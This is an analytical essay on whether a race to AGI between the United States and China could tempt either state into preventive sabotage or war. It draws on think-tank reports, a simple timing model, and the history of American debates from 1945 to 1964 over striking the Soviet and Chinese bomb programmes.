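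Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* makes a similar objection, arguing that AI has no finish line and that competitors can and will copy AGI. It notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. But that is much longer than any AI lead today, and a monopoly that short could still matter if AI progressed fast enough.

Other writers argue that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it. Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2025 that the history of military innovation supports this view. RAND (2026) divides AI competition into five races, including the race to develop AGI, the race to gain military power from AI, and the race to adopt it across the economy. A country could win the race to develop AGI and still lose the others.

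*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, likewise finds that building AGI would not automatically make a state dominant. The state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes it would fail to find them. It could also lose control of the system, or AGI could upset its domestic politics.

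These arguments make a lead of a few months look unlikely to be decisive, but they depend on people doing the slow work of adoption. AGI might do some of that work by redesigning factories or writing the software that connects a model to existing weapons. Progress could also be dangerously uneven if AI research and hacking moved far ahead of everything else. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research.

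### What American leaders believe

President Trump has talked about AI as a race with one winner. In July he said that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race" (IANS, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026). When a reporter in Ireland asked in September whether the industry should slow down, he replied that he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026).

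It is hard to know how much to read into this. Trump was arguing against regulation and did not mention superintelligence or war. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump announced that they had agreed on joint guardrails for AI.

The idea of a decisive lead was popular in Washington before Trump returned to office. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, many people in policy circles came to believe after the release of ChatGPT that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got it first would dominate for a long time. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Katzke and Futerman judged that most American politicians still wanted only a general lead in technology.

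The US government has no settled public position on what it would do if China were about to develop AGI first. CNAS recommends an exercise to determine when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It also recommends that the government prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first.

### What Chinese leaders believe

Most of the evidence suggests that Chinese leaders care more about using AI than about reaching AGI first. VandeHei reports that the five-year plan released in March mentions AI 52 times, about five times as often as the previous plan, and that the government wants AI in use across 90% of the economy by 2030. Chan told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and see AI as a powerful general-purpose technology (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026).

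In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee compares AI to electricity. He argues that after a breakthrough, the advantage soon passes from elite researchers to the many engineers who find uses for it. *American Affairs* calls this perhaps the most influential view of AI in China and traces it to Lee's book.

China may also be adapting to a weak position. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies competing on efficiency, adoption and robotics, partly because American export controls leave them short of chips. With more chips, they might put more effort into AGI, which the founder of DeepSeek and the chief executive of Alibaba already discuss openly.

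Other evidence suggests that Beijing takes AGI seriously. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research organisation, argues that China treats frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption as equally necessary, and an August 2025 government plan, it says, included targets linked to AGI. In January 2025 *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's newspaper, published an article on AGI and war by two scholars at the National Defence University, according to a translation on the forum LessWrong. CNAS concludes that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley.

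Chinese discussion has recently moved closer to the American debate. jacquesthibs reports that in November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article warning that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Some readers take the article as the journal's opinion and not a change of policy, and it does not call for slowing down. The head of AI research at Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence.

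Mueller, in the papers by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy the technology and try to put it to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Under this plan, an attack would backfire by delaying the research China hoped to copy, and spying would matter more. China's strength in manufacturing makes the plan plausible, but no public statement shows that Chinese leaders have adopted it.

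### What would change these beliefs

A Chinese plan to follow quickly works only if China can catch up before the United States has time to exploit its lead. Clear signs of an intelligence explosion would undermine China's confidence that it can catch up in time, and so would an effective American crackdown on smuggling, distillation and espionage.

Mazarr thinks both governments could change their minds if a single, obvious threshold appeared and one of them faced the prospect of strategic defeat. For example, an AI might shut down a well-defended military network or reliably track nuclear submarines, which would give leaders a more concrete reason for fear than a higher benchmark score.

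American talk of dominance could have a similar effect. Katzke and Futerman point to a 2024 essay in which Amodei hoped that democracies could use AI to gain lasting military superiority, which he called an "eternal 1991". A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to see an American lead as a threat to China, whatever engineers thought was possible.

Burdette and Demelash find that preventive attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military power, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever is first. The newsletter Import AI describes a dilemma for government advisers: explaining how powerful AI could become might make leaders more willing to attack, but keeping them uninformed also seems reckless.

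Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also see danger in a race driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will stay far ahead. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient so that a rival would gain less by attacking it. Experience could weaken the belief too. If a rival matched the first country's AGI within months, or if AGI took years to change what armies could do, leaders would have less reason to think that coming second meant defeat.

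## How the speed of progress and the size of a lead affect the temptation to strike

A government that considers a rival's AGI lead intolerable still has to attack in time and do enough damage to matter. Four quantities, all measured in months, describe the problem:

- L is the lead, or how far the leading country's AI is ahead of its rival's.
- T is the time from the first visible sign of a breakthrough until the leader has a decisive advantage.
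- d is the time the rival needs to notice the sign and decide to attack.
- s is the delay that an attack would cause to the leader's programme.

The window is the period in which an attack could still change the outcome. If the window lasts T months and the rival cannot act for the first d months, an attack comes in time only if d is less than T.

The attack should also at least erase the lead, so s should be at least L. If nobody attacks, the leader gets its decisive advantage in month T, and the rival reaches the same level in month T + L. An attack delays the leader until month T + s. If s equals L, the two countries get there at the same time, and if s is larger, the rival gets there first.

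Suppose the lead is six months, which is within the American lead of about four to nine months today.

| L | T | d | s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 4 | 9 | The attack comes in time, and the rival ends up three months ahead |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 9 | The attack comes a month too late |
| 6 | 12 | 4 | 3 | The attack comes in time, but the leader stays three months ahead |

In the top row, the rival attacks in month 4, eight months before the leader would have gained its advantage. The attack delays the leader from month 12 to month 21, and the rival gains the advantage first, in month 18.

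These calculations assume that only the leader loses time. If the leader hit back and set the rival's programme back by four months, the rival's attack would have to delay the leader by at least ten months, so a nine-month delay would no longer be enough.

However, the rival may not need to catch up completely. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that the United States would not automatically become supreme by building superintelligence a week before China. The outcome depends on the gap in capabilities, and China is unlikely to lose its place as a great power if its AI stays nearly as good as America's. If a three-month lead is too small to be decisive, even the weak attack in the bottom row is enough. The rival could also attack twice, although the leader would probably guard its data centres better after the first attack.

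### Fast and slow progress

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A faster takeoff makes any given lead more valuable but leaves the rival less time to respond.

Suppose that getting from the first visible sign to a decisive advantage takes 24 months' worth of AI progress at today's pace. The rival is again six months behind and needs four months to respond.

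| Pace of progress | T | What a six-month lead is worth, in progress at today's pace | Time left after the rival has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 24 months | 6 months | 20 months |
| Twice as fast | 12 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| Four times as fast | 6 months | 24 months | 2 months |
| Eight times as fast | 3 months | 48 months | None |

At today's pace of progress, the rival has plenty of time to attack, but a gap of six months' progress hardly justifies a war. At eight times that pace, the gap grows to four years' worth of today's progress, and the rival can't attack soon enough to prevent it. With these numbers, the rival can no longer attack in time once progress reaches six times today's pace. The temptation to attack is greatest somewhat below that threshold, where the lead is already frightening and there is still time to act.

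Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in Import AI that preventive attacks would be more likely if AI improved itself and quickly changed the military balance. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, he says, countries may feel that they have time to catch up. The table also shows the risk rising with speed, until progress is so fast that the rival can't respond.

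Progress in a real takeoff would probably not be steady. If AI research sped up, the early months would look unremarkable, and a rival might overestimate how long it had. The lead could also grow, because the leader would have better AI to help with its research. If a six-month lead grew to ten months while the rival decided what to do, an attack that caused a nine-month delay would no longer erase it. This gives the rival a reason to attack early.

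### Attacking on weaker evidence

A government that expects a very fast takeoff can also prepare to respond faster. It could draw up plans years ahead, hide malicious software in the power systems of foreign data centres, and choose in advance which signs would trigger an attack. If these preparations cut d from four months to two, an attack would come in time even if T were only three months. But leaders would have to decide on two months of evidence, with little chance to talk to the other side first.

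Uncertainty about T adds to the pressure. Suppose a government thinks T is equally likely to be three months or twelve. If it spends four months confirming the evidence, it will be too late half the time. If it acts after two months, it will always be in time but will respond to more false alarms. Acting early would make the mistaken wars that Debs and Monteiro describe more likely, even though the government had chosen carefully.

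Owen Cotton-Barratt's *AI takeoff and nuclear war* explains how a fast takeoff could make each of Fearon's causes of war worse. A state that got far enough ahead could break its word without fear of punishment, so a rival might attack before that happened. Similarly, if a new technology would soon let one state destroy another's nuclear weapons in a first strike, the incentive to attack could arise before the technology was ready.

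Faster progress would also give governments more secrets, and more valuable ones. A state with a secret weapon may be unable to use it as a warning, because even a small demonstration would give rivals a chance to study it and respond. If the weapon stays secret, a rival might badly misjudge its chances when it decides to fight.

Cotton-Barratt expects ordinary mistakes to become more common too. Leaders would have no similar period to learn from, and they might not understand what a technology due within the year would mean for them. Some might also care less about avoiding war. A dictator who expected AI to replace the soldiers and officials he depends on would have less reason to worry about what they thought of a nuclear war.

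One of his arguments does not rely on a theory of war. If AI is equally likely to raise or lower the risk of nuclear war tenfold, a risk that starts at 0.1% a year will become either 1% or 0.01%. The average is about 0.5%, five times the original risk. This is a good reason to take the problem seriously, but a weak basis for a forecast, since nothing shows that the two outcomes are equally likely or that the factor is ten.

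### Why a country with AGI might attack

The most detailed study of when states would attack over AGI is by Burdette and Demelash. They identify four variables that affect the risk, which Import AI quotes from a later version of the paper:

- What kind of shift in power a state expects, including how large, fast and lasting it would be.
- How well different kinds of preventive attack would work.
- How much each kind would cost.
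- Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. This includes a future in which the rival never attacks but uses its strength to make excessive demands.

The timing model covers only the expected shift in power and whether an attack would work. An attack that meets both of the model's conditions can still be a terrible idea, because it might cause enormous losses or the two countries might have got along anyway.

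Burdette and Demelash judged war unlikely based on three scenarios of how the pressure for preventive action could lead to it. One reason to agree is that leaders would have to believe four things at once: that AGI was about to shift power decisively and permanently, that this would leave them at the mercy of enemies set on destroying them, that force could prevent the shift, and that the attack would not escalate into a general war that destroyed them anyway. If each belief had a 30% chance and the four were independent, the chance that leaders held all four would be less than 1%.

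The real figure could be much higher because the beliefs are connected. A government that fears AGI will probably tend to think the worst of the country building it. Sabotage also requires far less conviction than war, since a government might try it even if it thought success was unlikely.

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the revised version of their paper, extends their finding about AGI monopolies from wars to all preventive attacks. It concludes that such attacks are more likely to aim at preserving a monopoly than at preventing one, even when the attack is sabotage and the victim never responds with force.

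Timing may be part of the explanation. A country that is six months behind gains little from an attack that delays the leader by three months, because it will still be three months behind. If the leader instead delays its rival by three months, its lead grows from six months to nine. The leader benefits from any delay it causes, but the country behind may need to cause a very long one to catch up.

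The leader also knows sooner when to strike, because it can see that its own AGI works, while its rival has to infer this from satellite photographs, intercepted messages and rumours. The leader still has to find the rival's facilities and attack before the rival catches up, but AGI might help with both, for example by finding ways into the rival's networks. The leader would also know from experience how valuable AGI was, when others might still doubt it.

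A leader also has good reasons to hold back. It is already winning, and it could spend its effort on extending its lead. Its rival may have nuclear weapons, and an attack could provoke the conflict the leader hoped to prevent. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had the atomic bomb. The finding is therefore about which of two unlikely attacks is more likely. If American companies reach AGI first, an American attack on China's programme would be worth watching for, as well as a Chinese attack on America's.

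If AGI turns out to depend on very large amounts of compute, Burdette and Demelash suggest reducing the risk by spreading AI development across many protected data centres with spare capacity, so that an attack would cause less delay. If the delay, s, fell from nine months to three, a rival six months behind could no longer erase the lead with one attack. The delay to a real programme is hard to estimate. Spreading out development would also do less to discourage a country that already had AGI from attacking, since even a short delay to its rival would lengthen its lead.

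### Whether a faster race would be safer

In the RAND papers, Kreps and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disagree about how the speed of progress affects the risk of conflict. Kreps fears a long, murky approach to AGI, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states feel less safe. The dilemma is worst when those states can't tell whether the steps are meant for defence or attack. Between 1945 and 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through dangerous crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

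Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. Companies and countries cut corners on safety when they race, and he points out that in 2025 the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. He warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before anyone can stop them, much as trading programs crashed the stock market within minutes in 2010. He also warns of preventive war, which he calls preemptive. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to build contacts between their armed forces. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, and leaders who thought they were about to lose their last chance might attack on incomplete information.

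A calculation illustrates their disagreement. If the approach to AGI takes 20 years and carries a 3% risk of war each year, the total risk is about 46%. If it takes two years at the same annual risk, the total falls to about 6%, which supports Kreps. But if the faster race raised the annual risk to 26%, nearly nine times as high, the total would be about the same as over 20 years. A faster approach is safer only if it shortens the dangerous period by a larger factor than it raises the annual risk. These percentages are only illustrative, and nobody has measured how much speed adds to the annual risk.

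Kreps's case for speed assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published tests, the size of data centres and what companies disclose about their models. She also hopes that AGI would help prevent wars, for example by predicting how a rival would react to a blockade, though she admits that such predictions could be wrong and that leaders might trust them too much. Openness is also hard to achieve, because a country that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own puts itself at a disadvantage.

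Openness would also let a government notice a rival's breakthrough sooner. That would make d smaller and leave the government more time to attack.

Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they expect AGI at different times. Kreps assumed in 2025 that it was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Recent progress and forecasts are much closer to his view. If the forecasts are right, the long approach that Kreps feared will not happen. But the race will not be as open as she hoped, because outsiders still cannot compare the companies' unreleased models, despite published tests and METR's work at Anthropic. A fast and partly hidden race should worry both Kreps and Brundage.

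Cotton-Barratt thinks a lasting slowdown would help, though he finds it hard to name measures that would bring one about. He is more doubtful about a temporary pause, because progress might be more explosive afterwards and some states might carry on in secret. If chips and untested ideas piled up during a pause and made the pace afterwards four times today's instead of twice, T in the earlier table would fall from 12 months to six, and a four-month response would leave two months instead of eight. A pause could still be worthwhile if governments used it to reach a common understanding of the situation.

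He also wants them to agree early about how to share the power that AI brings, as well as the wealth, since many leaders want power for its own sake. Clark's dilemma about whether to tell leaders how powerful AI could become applies here, and Cotton-Barratt favors telling them. He grants that not telling them might sometimes turn out well, but doesn't think anyone should rely on that.

### How short the window might be

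In November, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all of its forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group's forecasters now give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

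Suppose that AI replacing human researchers is the visible sign of a coming decisive advantage, and that AI has given its owner that advantage by the time it beats top experts at nearly everything. If both events happen in 2027, T, the time between the sign and the advantage, would be less than 12 months. A rival that needed four months to respond would have less than eight months to spare. If the events came only three months apart, it could not respond in time.

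The window could easily be longer, especially if a decisive advantage depended on new weapons and not on hacking alone. It could also be shorter, because a company might use automated researchers for months before outsiders found out. If automated researchers arrived 12 months before the decisive advantage but stayed secret for the first four, a rival that needed four months to respond would have only four months left to attack.

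A nervous government might not wait for automated researchers and could instead treat METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic as the first visible sign. The window would then already be open, and a government that needs four months could be ready to decide by the spring of 2027. But the estimate covers only one company and is also the main evidence behind the new AI Futures forecasts, so a government that relied on both would have less independent evidence than it appeared to have.

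The date when AGI arrives may matter less than how fast AI improves afterwards. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* presents a scenario set on the *AI 2027* timeline that depends more on takeoff speed than on the date, and suggests that much of it would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035. The timing model doesn't include the date either. But a later date would give governments more time to protect data centres, work out how to verify agreements and set up ways to talk in a crisis. Brundage notes that Washington and Moscow set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how badly they needed one.

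## American debates about striking the Soviet and Chinese bomb programmes, 1945–1964

Only the United States had atomic bombs from 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. China tested its first in October 1964. In both cases, some American officials wanted to use force while the rival was still weak. Their debates show how a government behaved when it was about to lose a monopoly, which is when Burdette and Demelash consider a preventive attack most likely.

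The main history of the debate about striking the Soviet programme is Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988). The title refers to the idea that America's nuclear advantage was losing value every year. Trachtenberg found that talk of preventive war was surprisingly common in the early nuclear age, and that worry about the shifting balance influenced American policy until about 1954.

### What the atomic monopoly could achieve

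For most of the monopoly, the United States had very few bombs. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives these totals, where a megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT:

| Year | Bombs | Combined force (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
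| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 |

Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures, such as 6 bombs for 1945 and 235 for 1949, but they show the same slow start. In 1948 the Air Force also had only about 30 bombers that could carry an atomic bomb.

*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes the plans for a war with the Soviet Union. In the first plan, from 1946, bombers would fly from Britain, Egypt and India to attack Soviet industry, and an invasion might follow. By 1948 the planners expected American and British troops to retreat across Europe and try to stop the Soviet army at the Rhine.

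The US war plan in force in 1949 called for atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days. It assumed that the Soviet Union had started the war, but the likely results of the attacks mattered just as much to anyone who wanted the United States to start one. Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) estimated those results for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*. Even if every bomb reached its target, the attacks would destroy only 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity, and the Soviet Union could repair some of the damage. The attacks would kill up to 2.7 million people, about a tenth of the population of the 70 cities, while the Soviet Union had just survived a war that killed about ten times as many.

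Harmon's committee thought the bombing would make most Soviet people more willing to fight, and did not expect the government to surrender or lose control. It expected fuel shortages to weaken the Soviet army later, but did not think the bombing would seriously hinder the army's first advances into Western Europe and the Middle East. The committee still wanted to use the bomb early in any war, because nothing else could do so much damage so quickly.

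### The advocates of preventive war

Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if any country that was not a firm and trusted ally began making atomic weapons, a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy its ability to make them.

Between 1945 and 1948 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, and should threaten war if it refused. In a private letter of May 1948 he accepted that the Soviet army might overrun Western Europe and do irreparable damage there, but he still thought the war would be worth fighting. He later explained that he had expected Moscow to give way, but that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out. Such an ultimatum was a way of bargaining over future power, as in Chadefaux's model, but the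 Harmon committee's findings suggest that the threat behind it was weaker than Russell supposed.

Air Force officers believed that no defence could stop every bomber, which seemed to imply that the United States should destroy enemy bombers and their bases first. General Orvil Anderson, who became head of the Air War College in 1947, was the main author of an official study of the bombing of Japan. According to Gentile, the study argued that an enemy commits an act of war merely by building a force intended to destroy the United States eventually. Under that definition, almost any hostile arms programme could justify an attack.

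In 1947 a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini proposed redefining aggression so that American forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs put brackets around the proposal to draw President Truman's attention to it, and told him that the decision was political.

Gentile calls all of this preventive war, but part of it was closer to preemption, because several officers wanted to attack only if the Soviet Union was preparing to strike. But nobody defined how early preparation began, and an officer who counted building bombers as preparation was in practice arguing for preventive war.

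Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, argued publicly for preventive war on 25 August 1950, two months after the Korean War began. He said the United States should pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". He said this would make Americans the first "aggressors for peace". The State Department quickly disowned the speech, and the next year Truman sent Matthews to Ireland as ambassador.

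A week after the speech, a newspaper quoted Anderson as saying he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week" if given the order. The Air Force's chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, suspended him at once, and Anderson soon retired. In Gentile's account, Vandenberg acted because Anderson had openly challenged the policy of containing the Soviet Union and frightened the public. Truman said in a radio address that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

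### NSC 68 and Eisenhower's doubts

Truman's advisers had already considered preventive war in secret. The Soviet test of August 1949 came years earlier than they expected. Three weeks later, CIA analysts who had not yet learned of the test still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. In early 1950, Paul Nitze of the State Department led a review of American strategy. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, he thought war was considerably more likely than it had been the previous autumn.

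*NSC 68*, the National Security Council paper that Nitze's team wrote, warned that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise atomic attack. It considered four courses of action: continuing as before, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of strength.

NSC 68 rejected preventive war for two reasons. First, an American attack would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. Second, a surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans", and responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". NSC 68 did allow preemption, meaning a strike when a Soviet attack was already on its way or about to begin.

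NSC 68 recommended the build-up. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* notes that the government had not formally approved the paper when the Korean War broke out. The war led Truman and Congress to fund the build-up, and military spending roughly tripled. The two-period example of bargaining leaves out this option, in which a declining state tries to reverse its decline by arming itself, without fighting or giving way.

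Trachtenberg sees the build-up as less defensive than it looks. He argues that American leaders avoided a showdown in late 1950 largely because they felt too weak for one, and that they became more willing to take risks as their forces grew. Although rearmament removed one reason for war, it also made war look more winnable.

President Eisenhower considered preventive war after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953. In a memorandum to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that September, he worried that an endless arms race could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. If so, he wrote, Americans might have to ask whether their duty to future generations required them "to initiate war at the most propitious moment". Powell describes the same motive, in which a state fights because deterring a rival forever would cost too much.

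Eisenhower considered preventive war against the Soviet Union but never acted on the idea. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider provoking a war before the Soviet thermonuclear threat grew too large. The Army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected that this would violate the country's founding principles. Eisenhower asked a group of officers what anyone would do with a victory that left starvation and ruin from the Elbe to Vladivostok. In August he told reporters that preventive war had become impossible, and by early 1955 the government had explicitly rejected it in official policy.

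### Why the United States held back

The shortage of bombs explains American restraint best in the early years. At the end of 1948 the United States had 50 bombs by the Energy Department's count, fewer than the number of cities in its war plan. But the stockpile grew almost sevenfold between 1949 and 1953, and the United States still did not attack.

Throughout this period, the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by threatening Western Europe, so the Soviet Union could deter the United States to some extent even before it had an atomic bomb. By 1953 it had around 120 bombs, according to later estimates. Few could have reached American cities, but many could have reached American allies. The United States did not have enough bombs for a decisive attack until after its monopoly had ended, so a preventive war never looked likely to succeed decisively without heavy losses.

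The moral objections are harder to weigh, because the people who made them usually also expected the war to go badly. But Nitze's team and Ridgway made them in secret papers, with no public to impress, which suggests that they meant them. Public opinion also discouraged preventive war. The reaction to Matthews and Anderson showed that even talking about it was politically damaging, though NSC 68 assumed that most Americans would support the war once it began.

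Confidence in containment also discouraged preventive war. The diplomat George Kennan argued in 1947 that Soviet power would mellow or break up if the West held firm. A government that expects its position to improve has no reason to start a preventive war. By 1950 Nitze's team thought the trend was running against the United States but that spending could reverse it.

### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb

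China had no bomb in 1963 and no means of striking American cities, so attacking it looked far less dangerous than attacking the Soviet Union. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later dismissed the White House discussions of an attack as just talk. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified documents to show that officials made plans and that Bundy was central to the effort.

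In January 1963 Bundy told the CIA director that Kennedy considered a nuclear-armed China "intolerable". Another official remembered Kennedy musing that an "anonymous airplane" might destroy China's nuclear plants, since there were only a couple.

That April the Joint Chiefs sent a list of ways to make China accept a nuclear test ban, including propaganda, a blockade, sabotage by agents from Taiwan, air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. But Curtis LeMay, the Air Force general who was acting chairman, called overt force "unrealistic". He warned that China might sign a ban under pressure and then break it, and that an American attack might lead to retaliation and a wider war. The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly gave in.

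Kennedy tried to get that cooperation. In May the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, would not discuss the matter. In July Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman raised it in Moscow with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who replied that having nuclear weapons would make China more restrained.

Taiwan was more willing, and in September Chiang Ching-kuo, its president's son, proposed that the United States transport commandos for a raid. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He did not want another failure like the Bay of Pigs, the American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. The two governments still agreed to study the idea. By December the Joint Chiefs had also completed a plan for conventional air strikes, but it required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

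Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, made the strongest case against attacking. Burr and Richelson describe his two main studies. In the first, from 1963, he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. He thought Chinese leaders would probably remain cautious because the United States could devastate China and China could not do the same to the United States.

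The second study, finished in April 1964, examined four ways to attack:

- American bombers would need too many flights to destroy the targets completely.
- Taiwan's air force could not do the job alone, and Washington could not hide its help.
- Agents inside China could not attack the plants because the United States had no such agents available.
- A team of 100 men dropped from Taiwan could do great damage but could not destroy a plant completely.

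Johnson estimated that a successful attack would delay the Chinese bomb by perhaps four or five years. China would then probably rebuild underground, with stronger air defences. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. The United States also might not know where all the targets were.

American intelligence was worse than Johnson realised. Analysts believed China would make its first bomb from plutonium, as the other nuclear powers had, and thought they had found the reactor producing it at Baotou. China was actually using enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which the analysts considered far behind schedule. Even a perfect raid on Baotou would have left the Lanzhou plant standing. In late August 1964 analysts identified the test site at Lop Nur from satellite photographs, but they did not expect a test before the end of the year. China exploded its first bomb there on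 16 October.

By then President Lyndon Johnson, who had succeeded Kennedy in November 1963, had decided not to attack. On 15 September 1964 his senior advisers agreed that a Chinese test was preferable to "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would consider striking the plants only if the United States and China were already fighting. Johnson approved this advice and another approach to the Soviet Union, but Dobrynin again showed no interest.

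Burr and Richelson think the coming election probably influenced President Johnson, who was running as the peace candidate, but they can't say how much. He also wanted to keep China out of the Vietnam War. Nobody knows what Kennedy would have done, because he was killed before the planner Johnson finished the study of possible attacks. The fear behind the plans turned out to be exaggerated, since China did not menace its neighbours with its new weapons in the way Kennedy had expected.

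### Comparing the atomic monopoly with an AGI monopoly

A large AI data centre is easier to find than the Soviet bomb programme was in the 1940s, but photographs may reveal little about what it is doing. Analysts saw the Chinese nuclear sites at Baotou and Lanzhou in photographs and misjudged what was happening at both. An AI programme would be even harder to judge, because the same building could be training a breakthrough model or answering customers' questions.

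A nuclear programme also stops being secret when it tests a bomb. American aircraft collected debris from the Chinese test, and within days scientists knew that the bomb contained uranium. An AGI kept inside a laboratory would not give rivals this kind of physical evidence.

The atomic monopoly lasted 49 months, five to twelve times as long as the current American lead in AI. American officials took 20 months to get from Bundy's conversation with the CIA director to President Johnson's decision not to attack China, five times the four-month response time assumed in the timing model. At that speed, an AGI monopoly of a few months would end before the government decided what to do. Leaders who knew this might decide faster, with less analysis, and act before anyone had written the kind of study that helped restrain Washington in 1964.

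A short AGI monopoly could still be more useful than the American atomic monopoly was. More than three years after Hiroshima, the United States had only 50 bombs because it had to manufacture each one. A company can copy a finished model onto all its suitable chips almost at once, although new weapons would still have to be built in factories.

China is also far more dangerous to attack today than the Soviet Union or China was in the early Cold War. The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs until 1949, and China had none until 1964. China now has more than 600 nuclear warheads, and it has missiles that can reach American cities. The United States did not attack either country before that country could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and it has much stronger reasons not to attack China now.

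The record is a weaker guide to what China would do if the United States were about to get AGI first. The closest parallel is Stalin's position after Hiroshima. He ordered a crash programme and relied on spies inside the Manhattan Project. He did not attack the United States, and he had no good way to do so. China could also respond with a crash programme and espionage, as Mueller suggests it might, but it has cyber weapons and missiles that Stalin lacked.

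Nuclear deterrence also made a rival's bomb easier to tolerate. Robert Johnson argued that China would stay cautious because American nuclear forces could still destroy it. If leaders believed that a rival's AGI would soon disable their own nuclear forces, they would no longer find that argument reassuring. It therefore matters a great deal whether Fearon is right to expect deterrence to survive AGI, and whether the leaders of both countries expect the same.

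## Sabotage, assassination and air strikes against nuclear programmes

The United States decided against attacking the Soviet and Chinese bomb programmes, but governments have attacked the nuclear programmes of weaker countries many times. These attacks are the closest historical examples of states using force to keep a technology from a rival. Four things matter in each case: how long the attack delayed the programme, whether the target tried harder afterwards, whom it blamed, and whether the conflict escalated.

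### Attacks planned and carried out

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Kreps later contributed to the RAND papers on AGI.

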